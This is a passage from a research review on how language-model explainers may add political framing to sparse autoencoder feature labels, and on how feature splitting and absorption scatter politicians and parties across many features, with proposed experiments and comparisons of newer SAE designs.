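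*Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for explaining language models, describes the same problem for features in general. A concept that makes no sense may result from a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad interpretation, and researchers lack ways to tell which. The paper also warns that labels written by language models are highly sensitive to the prompt. Different prompts would therefore be another source of differences between explainers.

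### Why scoring misses framing

In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) distinguish a phrase's denotation, which is what it refers to, from its connotation, which includes the attitude it conveys. The two phrases in the title have the same denotation but very different connotations. Scoring methods such as detection test only a label's denotation, because they compare the texts that fit the label with the texts on which the feature fires.

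For feature 9358 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia has the label "mentions of illegal or undocumented individuals" from gpt-3.5-turbo and "references to undocumented immigrants" from gpt-4o-mini, both written with the same method. The first applies the word "illegal" to people, which many readers would consider loaded. A scorer would probably take both labels to mean people living in a country without legal permission and accept nearly the same texts for each.

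A short calculation shows how little the scores could differ. Suppose that a detection test has $P$ activating and $N$ non-activating texts, and that changing from one label to the other changes the scorer's verdict on $d_P$ of the first and $d_N$ of the second. The balanced accuracies then differ by at most

$$\left|\mathrm{BA}_1 - \mathrm{BA}_2\right| \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_P}{P} + \frac{d_N}{N}\right)$$

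With 50 texts of each kind, changing one verdict in each group makes the labels' scores differ by at most 0.02. A new sample of texts could easily reverse a difference that small. If no verdicts change, the scores are identical, no matter how offensive one of the labels is.

Detection scores stay stable when labels are paraphrased, which is usually an advantage but is a drawback here. This stability hasn't been tested with loaded wording. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used Gemini Flash both to write the paraphrases and to score them, and did not try to change their political tone. A scorer might treat "illegal aliens" as a label for texts that contain those exact words, and reject texts about "undocumented workers". The scores would then differ because the scorer had read the label as a quotation.

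Scores can reveal framing when the framing adds a factual condition to the label. If feature 10952 fires on Trump in any context and 30 of 50 activating texts mention allegations, the longer label is too narrow, like "Republican senators" in the earlier example. With a strict scorer, its detection score can reach only 0.80, compared with 1.00 for "references to Donald Trump". But if the test uses only the strongest examples and nearly all of them concern allegations, both labels will score close to 1.00.

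### Language models as political annotators

No published study appears to have directly tested whether explainers add political framing to feature labels. The closest work is probably *DECODE* (2026), in which experts used clusters of similar labels from several explainers to examine features in general. When the activating examples were ambiguous, the clusters influenced what the experts looked for. One expert read the cluster "missing" before the examples, searched for that pattern, found few matches and marked the label for revision. But a political framing shared by several explainers would be harder to notice if it fitted some of the examples.

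The other evidence comes from studies that use language models to classify or describe political text. These tasks resemble labelling because the model reduces a passage to a few words. However, an explainer has to find what many passages have in common, so the effects may differ in size in feature labelling.

#### The effect of a name

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and attributed each to one of four parties or to none. Two OpenAI models and two Llama models rated each statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. Naming a party changed how the models rated identical statements. This table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with naming no party.

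| Party named | Change in "positive" | Change in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The name of the centre-right People's Party also made verdicts more negative, though by less. Human coders in the original experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. In a statistical analysis that allows direct comparison, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" verdict by 22 points among people and 46 among the language models. The models were drawing on accurate information about the parties, since the Greens do tend to be more favourable to immigration. An explainer with the same bias would describe a party's usual positions even when the passages don't express them.

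Those models are now old, but later studies found similar effects. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. Seven models, in six languages, judged the sentiment that each sentence expressed towards the politician. If $H(Y_i)$ is the entropy of the verdicts on sentence $i$ across all the names, the inconsistency over $m$ sentences is

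$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(Y_i)$$

This measure was above zero for every model in every language, meaning that the politician's name affected how the models judged sentences. On average, they judged sentences naming left-wing or centrist politicians more favourably than sentences naming right-wing or far-right ones. Larger models had stronger biases. They also tend to write more accurate feature labels, so a more capable explainer may improve a label's accuracy without making it more neutral.

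Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* before Spain's election of November 2026. They removed the leaders' and parties' names from 1,075 posts by three party leaders. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, playing 791 invented citizens, then judged each post with no author and under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10 on average, and naming Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party VOX lowered it by 0.19.

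The average hides differences between the invented citizens. Left-wing ones penalised Sánchez least, and right-wing ones penalised Feijóo least. These results show that a name can change how a model reads a text, but not which way a particular explainer leans, because explainers are not normally asked to play a citizen. Yeste and colleagues also describe *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a larger follow-up to the European name-swapping study. It covered 1.9 billion data points and again found that models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones.

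Nationality can have the same effect as party. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Average agreement was above 90 percent when the source was hidden, but fell for all four models when the researchers attributed the statements to "a person from China". The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the source was "a person" and 0 percent when it was a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

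#### Descriptions and summaries

Feature labels are free text, so studies of how models describe politics may be more relevant than studies of fixed categories. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), models from several countries described prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in these descriptions differed between models from different regions, between American models, and between languages for the same model. The models received no passages to summarise, so the differences came from what they had learned in training.

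Results for summaries are more mixed. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, had four models summarise 20,344 American news articles in three ways: by default, from a Democratic viewpoint and from a Republican one. They then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan version and calculated

$$\mathcal{P} = \mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{Dem}} - \mathrm{accuracy}_{\mathrm{Rep}}$$

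A negative value means the default summaries were harder to distinguish from the Democratic versions than from the Republican ones. The strongest bias was −9.49 percentage points, on gun control. However, a model that exaggerated its Republican summaries would also get a negative value, even if its default summaries were balanced.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) avoided this problem by using real articles for comparison. Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models wrote neutral summaries of centrist outlets' reports on 1,018 political events. The researchers then measured each summary's similarity to left-leaning and right-leaning outlets' coverage of the same event. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini's leaned further right than GPT's, but the effect was very small, a gap of 0.005 in cosine similarity.

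This is the best evidence that explainers may often write balanced labels. But a single loaded word can change what a label of three or four words, such as "far-right Heritage Foundation", means to most readers, even though it would hardly change the similarity of a whole paragraph.

#### Judging the side of a text

An explainer can also introduce framing by naming one side's viewpoint but not the other's. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 called left-leaning articles "center" more often than it did right-leaning ones, though not on every topic. An explainer with this tendency might label a feature for conservative commentary "conservative viewpoints" and a matching feature for progressive commentary "political discussion". Each label could seem reasonable alone, so a reader would notice the slant only by comparing the two.

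Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 misclassified left-leaning news more than right-leaning news, and took this as a sign that it leaned left. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemini but concluded that it leaned right, because it recognised the right's language better. For labels, the pattern of errors matters more than the model's supposed politics, and that pattern varied by topic. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the mistakes of all four models tended to the right on elections, while the mistakes of three models tended to the left on race.

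Some language models assign a political side to a text based on its topic alone. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool for tracking slant in news coverage, reports that the tool's language model associated climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, regardless of what the article argued. An explainer that did the same would give a partisan label to a feature for crime.

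Models can also exaggerate a political lean even when they get its direction right. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) used 9,830 articles that experts had also classified to estimate how an article's sentiment towards a topic affected whether annotators placed it on the left, centre or right. On several clearly partisan topics, including Trump and both main American parties, the models and the experts agreed on the direction of the effect. But without further training, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed effects roughly two to three times as large as the experts did. GPT-4o-mini also wrote several of the labels discussed here. It might, for example, label more favourable coverage of Trump "pro-Trump commentary" where an expert would see only a slight lean.

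The opposite mistake is to tone down a strong position. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three models with about 7 billion parameters classify 280 tweets about abortion. Of these tweets, 67.5 percent opposed abortion, but the models estimated 27.9, 43.9 and 43.9 percent because they classified too many as neutral. None of the alternative prompts corrected this. Larger explainers may do better. A bland label like "discussion of abortion" can still be as misleading as a loaded one if the feature fires only on text opposing abortion.

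### An experiment to separate the sources

To find where the framing comes from, researchers would have to change one part of the labelling process at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | If the framing changes, the likely source is |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer | Texts, marked tokens and prompt | The explainer |
| The politician or party named in the texts | Explainer, prompt and the rest of each text | The explainer's associations with the name |
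| Whether the texts show any name | Explainer, prompt and the rest of each text | The explainer's associations with the name |
| The political balance of the corpus | Explainer and prompt | The choice of texts |

The first comparison is feasible, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* already gave two explainers identical examples, although it compared only the scores and not the framing. The number and format of the examples would also have to stay fixed, because Puri and colleagues found that both affect label quality. Each explainer should write several labels for each feature, so that differences between explainers can be compared with differences between runs of the same explainer.

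For the name swap, researchers could replace Trump with Joe Biden in the texts for feature 10952, and do the reverse for a feature about Biden. Feature 10952 would probably not fire on the altered texts, but that doesn't matter because the swap tests only the explainer. The marks would stay on the name. If the method supplies promoted tokens, researchers would have to change those too, because a list with "Trump" and "Donald" at the top would reveal the original name.

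Swapping names doesn't work in some texts. Elbouanani and colleagues excluded sentences in which a new name would create a false statement or a grammatical error, such as those that give a politician's office. Hiding the name may still leave clues to who the person is. Yeste and colleagues found that 46 percent of their posts contained clues, such as speaking for the government, that made at least one of the three leaders an implausible author. Another option is to use plausible invented names, which reduced the inconsistency in most cases when Elbouanani and colleagues tried them, though some remained.

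People with different political views could then rate each label from −1 (unfavourable to the politician) to +1 (favourable), without knowing which explainer wrote it and with the name in the label covered. Let $y_{e,f,c}$ be the average rating of explainer $e$'s labels for feature $f$ when the texts contain name $c$. Following the design of Yeste and colleagues, the effect of the name is

$$\Delta_{e,f,c} = y_{e,f,c} - y_{e,f,\text{hidden}}$$

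If $\Delta$ is on average lower for Trump than for Biden on the same texts, the explainer is treating the two names differently. The experiment would need quite a lot of features. To detect an average effect of size $\delta$ four times out of five at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number required is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\Delta$ across features. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, which is only a guess, an effect of 0.10 like the one for Sánchez would take about 200 features, and one of 0.19 like Abascal's would take about 55. A single dictionary may not have 200 suitable features about politicians, so researchers would probably have to combine several.

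Researchers could test the influence of the texts by having the same explainer label each feature twice, once from the original examples and once from equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources. If the allegations disappeared from the label for feature 10952 when the texts were balanced, the original selection of texts would be the likely reason they had appeared. Researchers should also compare how strongly the feature fires on each group of sources before balancing them. If it fires strongly on critical coverage of Trump and barely at all on friendly coverage, the balanced set will hide that real difference.

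### When the feature itself encodes a viewpoint

A loaded label may be accurate. Tam's feature 9036, for example, fires on rhetoric against the administration on topics such as the tax authority, immigration enforcement and energy policy. A neutral label like "US government agencies" would leave out the opposition these texts share. Webson and colleagues found that word vectors, an older way of representing words as lists of numbers, mix viewpoint with subject. For highly partisan words in congressional speeches, 76 percent of a word's ten nearest neighbours were words used mostly by the same party. When the researchers trained a network to separate viewpoint from subject, this share fell to 59 percent in the part meant to represent only the subject. An SAE trained on a language model's activations could therefore plausibly contain features that represent a subject as one side sees it.

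A viewpoint belongs in the label only if it helps predict when the feature fires. A few test sentences would help decide this for feature 10952. In each one, the accusation comes before the name, as with the paired sentences about abortion.

| Test sentence | Feature for Trump | Feature for accusations against Trump | Feature for political scandals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the new golf course, reporters met Trump. | Fires | Silent | Silent |
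| Prosecutors investigating fraud questioned Trump. | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Prosecutors investigating fraud questioned the governor. | Silent | Silent | Fires |

If the feature fires equally on both sentences about Trump and not on the one about the governor, the allegations are framing and the label should omit them. If it fires only on the second sentence, the label should keep them. Researchers could test "far-right" in the label for feature 7648 in the same way, by scoring the label with and without the term on texts by mainstream conservatives and by the far right. If the feature fires on both groups' texts, the term makes the label less accurate.

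Even when a feature does encode a viewpoint, its label can describe that viewpoint without endorsing it. For example, "criticism of the Biden administration" attributes an opinion to the texts, while "the Biden administration's failures" presents that opinion as fact. Similarly, a feature that fires only on the words "illegal aliens" needs a label that quotes them, such as 'the phrase "illegal aliens"'. The label "undocumented immigrants" would be more neutral but wrong, because readers would expect the feature to fire on texts that avoid the phrase.

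This could also apply to feature 9358. Its promoted tokens include "immigrants", "undocumented" and "visas" but not "illegal". However, a feature that fires on "illegal" just before "immigrants" would be expected to promote "immigrants", not "illegal" itself. In that case, the older label, with both "illegal" and "undocumented", might be more informative than the more neutral one, especially for someone studying which term different newspapers use. A label such as 'the words "illegal" or "undocumented" before "immigrants"' would keep that information and make clear that the words come from the texts.

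## Politicians and parties spread across many features

An accurate, neutral label can still mislead if the feature covers only part of the concept the label names. A dictionary may have several features for one politician, or a feature for a party's politicians that never fires on the best-known of them. Each label may fit its own examples, so someone who checks labels one at a time is unlikely to notice what a feature misses.

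### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when one feature covers a concept in a small dictionary but several narrower features cover it in a larger one. For example, "Republican politicians" might split into "Republican senators" and "Republican governors". Feature absorption happens when the general feature remains but stops firing on some cases because a more specific feature fires on them instead. For example, "Republican politicians" would still fire on senators and governors, but not on Donald Trump, who has a separate feature.

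Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption* and consider it a more serious problem than splitting. They found an example of splitting in one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, which had one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". This does little harm because both features are easy to find and describe. With absorption, the general feature still seems to cover the whole concept, and its label doesn't indicate where the exceptions are.

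### Why training produces exceptions

Chanin and colleagues used artificial data to show that absorption can arise from the structure of the concepts alone. They trained an SAE with four features on four concepts, whose directions were at right angles so that none interfered with another. The first concept appeared in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When the second concept appeared only together with the first, much as "Trump" usually implies "Republican politician", the first feature fired only when the first concept appeared without the second, and the second feature's direction became the sum of both concepts' directions.

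The sparsity penalty explains why. As an illustration with invented numbers, let $r$ be the direction for "Republican politician" and $t$ the direction for "Trump", both of length 1 and at right angles. A mention of Trump produces the activation $r + t$. If the SAE has a separate feature for each direction, both fire at 1 and the L1 penalty is

$$1 \cdot \lVert r \rVert + 1 \cdot \lVert t \rVert = 2$$

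A single merged feature with the direction $(r+t)/\sqrt{2}$, also of length 1, rebuilds exactly the same vector by firing at $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty is then

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \left\lVert \frac{r+t}{\sqrt{2}} \right\rVert = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

The SAE keeps the general feature to represent other Republicans, but that feature no longer activates on Trump. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but the merged feature uses one of its $k$ active slots where separate features would use two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs as well.

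Intermediate solutions also save something. If the general feature fires at $1-\delta$ on Trump and the Trump feature supplies the rest, the penalty is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a penalty that ignores the length of the directions, where the saving is even larger.

Real text is less regular than the artificial data, since Trump also appears in texts about property and television that may have little to do with the Republican Party. In a variant of the data where the specific concept appeared without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. In another variant, where the general concept varied in strength, its feature fired at 0.22 or less alongside the specific one, and sometimes not at all. Partial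 absorption like this may be more typical of politicians than the general feature not firing at all, though this is an inference. It could still affect labels, because explainers that work from the strongest examples never receive the weak ones.

### A gap that detection usually misses

Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of Republican politicians, each in a separate text, and that 400 of them are of Trump. If the merged feature has fully absorbed Trump, the general feature fires on the other 600 mentions and nothing else, so it has perfect precision but only 60 percent recall.

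The label "Republican politicians" would nevertheless do very well on detection. None of the activating texts are about Trump, so the gap can only appear among the negatives. If 0.5 percent of texts mention Trump, the chance that 50 random negatives include none of them is

$$0.995^{50} \approx 0.78$$

A perfect scorer would therefore give the label a score of 1.00 in about 78 percent of tests. If a test did include one text about Trump, the scorer would wrongly accept it, but the score would fall only to 0.99.

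Hard negatives would work much better here. The merged feature and the general one have a cosine similarity of 0.71 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), so a method that takes negatives from neighbouring features would probably choose texts about Trump. Fifty of those texts would lower the label's score to 0.50. An explainer given the same texts could write "Republican politicians other than Trump", which would be accurate even though the concept is odd.

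### Measuring absorption in real dictionaries

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues chose a concept with a known answer for every token: its first letter. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and compared it with the SAE feature that matched it best. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

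No SAE matched the probes. In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction matched the probe's only about a fifth as closely as feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S".

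The researchers then switched features off one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the letter S fell. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed the same way as the probe. The model was therefore using the "short" feature to spell the word, and feature 6510's failure to activate was not just random error.

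The researchers measured splitting with k-sparse probing, which limits a probe to $k$ features. They chose the features by training a probe on all of them and keeping the $k$ with the largest weights. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ features raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the extra feature as part of a split. For the letter L, the score jumped when the probe could use both the lowercase and the capital feature.

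The same method would find the missing feature in the Trump example. The general feature alone has an F1 score of 0.75, and adding the Trump feature raises it to 1.00. But the method would count this as splitting. If a politician accounts for a share $s$ of all mentions and the general feature misses only that politician, adding the politician's feature raises the score by

$$\frac{s}{2-s}$$

which exceeds 0.03 only if $s$ is above about 6 percent. Less prominent politicians would fall below the threshold one by one, even if together they made up a large gap. A general feature that missed twelve politicians with 2 percent of mentions each would have a recall of 76 percent, but no single addition would count as a split.

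The absorption rate is meant to capture such cases. The researchers take the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the split features stay silent. They count an absorption if one other feature, whose direction has at least some similarity to the probe's, affects the model's answer far more than any other feature does. The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of positives that the probe finds}}$$

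Every SAE the researchers tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and others they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those where fewer features fired at once. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the general feature's role. It can't be measured after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later token.

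Spelling is a convenient but unusual test because a word's first letter is fixed, as "short" always starts with S. No published study appears to have measured absorption rates for politicians or parties. Measuring them would require texts that people had marked for each politician's party, and a probe that reliably recognised the party.

### Trump and the parties in one GPT-2 dictionary

Public labels suggest that political concepts spread over many features. This table lists features from a single Neuronpedia dictionary, which has 24,576 features for layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The labels are from gpt-4o-mini.

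| Feature | Label | Some promoted tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4966 | mentions of the name "Trump" | "supporters", "Donald", "impeachment" | 0.053% |
| 2135 | possessive constructions referencing Donald Trump | "own", "newest", "penchant" | 0.161% |
| 18403 | mentions of Donald J. Trump and his name variations | "merce", "ourt", "administ" | 0.279% |
| 816 | names of political figures, particularly Trump and Obama | "administration", "presidency", "playbook" | 0.271% |
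| 4488 | political figures, particularly relating to support or opposition | "'s", "orthodoxy", "supporters" | 0.420% |
| 10731 | names of political figures and candidates | "Clinton", "Sanders", "Trump" | 0.146% |
| 13176 | references to the President | "Barack", "Lyndon", "Donald" | 0.041% |
| 3915 | mentions of Hillary Clinton | "Rodham", "Clinton", "Hillary" | 0.018% |

The same dictionary contains feature 2157, which has conflicting labels about Trump and about an unusual symbol. It also contains a much broader feature that Neuronpedia labels "mentions of politicians and political activities", which fires on about one token in 67.

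Not all of these features are fragments of one concept. Feature 2135 promotes words that could follow "Trump's", so it may fire on the "'s" and feature 4966 on the name. GPT-2 treats these as two tokens, and features that fire on different tokens don't replace each other. Feature 2135 fires three times as often as feature 4966, which is puzzling because possessives of Trump's name can't be more common than the name itself. Either feature 2135 also fires on possessives of other people's names, or feature 4966 misses many mentions of Trump, as it would if other features had absorbed them.

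Feature 18403 fires even more often. The older explainer, gpt-3.5-turbo, labeled it as mentions of "a specific individual on Twitter". News sites that embed Trump's tweets credit them to "Donald J. Trump" with the account name, so both labels could come from the same examples. The feature might fire on tweet credits in general. The tokens it promotes support neither label.

A researcher could tell these apart by running several hundred sentences about Trump through the SAE, varying the form of the name, and recording which features fire on each token. If feature 4966 fires on the name nearly every time, the other features add detail. If it is inactive wherever a particular other feature fires, absorption is the likely explanation.

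Parties are also spread across several features. Neuronpedia has one feature for the abbreviation "GOP", which fires on 0.016 percent of tokens, and a Democratic Party feature that fires equally often. For feature 8692, one explainer's label refers specifically to the Republican Party and the other's refers to both parties. The tokens this feature promotes, such as "nominee" and "establishment", fit either label. Feature 4257 has a label about political entities "within a Republican context".

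Each layer has its own dictionary, so features from different layers are not splits of one another. Neuronpedia's GOP feature for layer 11 promotes many of the same tokens as the one for layer 5, including "orthodoxy" and "frontrunner". This is expected because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer, and each SAE can learn its own feature for it. Anyone counting the results of a search for "Republican" across all of GPT-2's layers could therefore count the same concept many times.

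A fair test of splitting compares dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer. Bloom published such a series for layer 8 in *Feature Splitting for GPT2-Small*. The smallest dictionary, with 768 features, has a feature that Neuronpedia labels "mentions of the Trump administration and related entities". A much larger one, with 49,152, has at least two related features, one for Donald Trump and actions involving him and one for the word "trump" and its variations. A dictionary of 24,576 features has one for the letters "R" and "D" as signs of party affiliation. The labels alone don't prove that the larger dictionary split the smaller one's feature, because different explainers wrote them. Comparing the features' directions, and where they fire on the same texts, would provide better evidence.

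### False differences between the parties

The most direct consequence is that a feature with a true label can still miss some of what the label describes. Suppose a chatbot mentions Republican and Democratic politicians 1,000 times each, and someone counts these mentions with one general feature for each party. The Republican feature has a recall of 60 percent because another feature has absorbed Trump. The Democratic feature has a recall of 95 percent because it misses only a few minor figures. The count would be 600 Republican mentions and 950 Democratic ones, so the chatbot would seem to mention Republicans less often. Lowering the firing threshold wouldn't help, because the Republican feature doesn't respond to Trump at all.

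Feature counts can mislead in the same way, which matters for studies such as one that counts political features in Gemma and Llama models. In the GPT-2 dictionary, three of the features above are specifically about Trump and one is about Hillary Clinton. A complete search could give a different ratio, but even a complete count would not show that the model knows more about Trump or leans towards Republicans. The corpus for this dictionary, OpenWebText, contains web pages shared on Reddit up to the late 2010s, so it probably mentions Trump very often. An SAE reduces its average error more by giving extra features to common subjects than to rare ones.

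Vocabulary can also create a difference. The Republican Party has a common second name, "GOP", and the Democratic Party has no equally common one, so a dictionary that responds to words may have more features for Republicans even if the texts discuss both parties equally. Mistaken labels also distort the count. The older label for feature 10731 names the Republicans Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio, but most of the politicians the feature promotes are Democrats, including Clinton, Obama and Biden. A count based on that label would probably assign the feature to the wrong party or to only one of the two.

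Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can score well on the usual tests even when it splits one of the network's features into several.

### No single correct set of features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that a large enough or better-trained dictionary would settle how many political features a model has. Canonical units would be a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

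When some features from a larger SAE were inserted into a smaller one, they improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Others could replace features that it already had. Training another SAE on the directions of an SAE's features showed that many features of a large SAE were combinations of features from a smaller one. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from related work, in which a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A Trump feature might similarly break down into "Republican", "president" and "businessman". Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, while large ones contain features that are not basic units. Leask suggests choosing a size that suits the task, so a study of parties and a study of individual politicians might reasonably use SAEs of different sizes.

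Features also change between SAEs of the same size. In June 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs from different random starting points and found that some features almost never reappeared. These unstable features mattered less individually, since removing a set of stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Together, however, the unstable features covered a limited region of the model's activity that was much the same in every run, so they were not simply noise. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked nearly as well in another. But each run divided the region into features differently. For example, one run might divide Republican politicians by office and another by period. Both sets of labels could be accurate, but a count of the features in either run would depend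 partly on chance.

Stability also doesn't rule out absorption. Gerasimov and colleagues treat two features as a match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, regardless of which texts they fire on. In the Trump example, the general feature has the direction $r$ whether or not it fires on Trump, so the general features from two runs would match perfectly even if only one of them fired on Trump. The merged Trump feature would also match a pure one, since their similarity is 0.71. A researcher would have to compare which texts the features fire on to notice the difference.

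The same researchers tried to build a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that less reproducible directions are useful for reconstruction.

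### SAEs designed to keep concepts together

Several newer designs try to prevent absorption during training. Matryoshka SAEs arrange the dictionary in nested groups of increasing size, and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If a general feature for Republican politicians is in the smallest group and the Trump feature is not, the general feature has to fire on Trump, because the smallest group must reconstruct the activation without the Trump feature. OrtSAE instead penalises features whose directions are too similar.

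Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that considers many inputs at once. For each feature $i$, the method finds the feature $j$ with the most similar direction and adds

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\right)$$

to the loss. Here $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero, and $Z_i$ lists the activations of feature $i$ across a batch of inputs. For the 1,000 Republican mentions, full absorption would cost

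$$0.5 \times \left(\sqrt{600} + \sqrt{800}\right) \approx 26.4$$

while separate features at right angles would cost nothing. The researchers also prove that the sum in brackets discourages absorption by itself, but only under a condition that depends on how common the two concepts are. In their tests, 88.1 percent of absorption pairs met it. With Trump at 40 percent of mentions, the condition holds only while $\delta$ is above about

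$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{600/400}} \approx 0.45$$

so the sum alone would reduce the absorption but not remove it, and the similarity weight would have to do the rest. Politicians who dominate coverage of their party are thus a harder case than most.

Jin and colleagues compared the designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 65,536 features and the first-letter task. They averaged the results over five training runs. Batch TopK is a version of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between inputs.

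| Design | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.931 |

The label scores, which come from a form of detection, are nearly the same for all four designs, but the worst design's absorption rate is more than five times that of the best. A user who relied on label scores to choose a dictionary would miss this difference.

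Matryoshka had the least absorption but slightly worse reconstruction than the others. Jin and colleagues warn that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. This could affect features for Republican and Democratic politicians, which are probably similar because both concern American politics. Nobody appears to have tested whether C²R keeps these features separate.

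Another approach builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), most features have a parent and can fire only when the parent does. For example, a Trump feature under "Republican politicians" could fire only when the "Republican politicians" feature is active. On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other two.

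Finding the right parent for a feature is difficult. Earlier methods treated one feature as another's parent if it fired on nearly all the tokens the other fired on. Under that rule, a feature for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" became the parent of a feature that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature happened to fire weakly on the political words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept, which excluded this pair. Some pairs in their trees still fail this requirement, and Tree SAEs have more features that never fire than other designs do.

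### Labelling groups of features

People who use an existing dictionary can't change how it was trained, but they can label related features together. A group fires whenever any of its members does, so a group with the general Republican feature and the Trump feature would have full recall in the example above. The explainer's examples and the activating texts used in detection would come from both features. Comparing parties by group would also reduce the effect of how finely the SAE had split each party.

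Some evidence suggests that groups are a better unit of analysis than single features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, first planned to test single features, but the number of words in each family of meanings dominated the results. They then measured whole families, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", in SAEs for Pythia-160M. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the results followed the order their theory predicted, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Random groups of words did not reproduce this pattern.

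They use "absorption" differently from Chanin and colleagues, for cases where one general feature replaces the specific ones. If $k$ specific concepts are active at once, $\alpha$ is the size of what sets each apart from the general concept, and each active feature costs $\lambda$, the general feature alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold falls from $2\alpha^2$ for two concepts to $1.25\alpha^2$ for five. Text that discusses many politicians together may therefore lead the autoencoder to learn a shared feature, such as feature 4488, whose older label lists Sanders, Trump, Obama and Clinton. A low absorption rate under one definition is not evidence of a low rate under the other, so anyone comparing dictionaries needs to state which definition they used.

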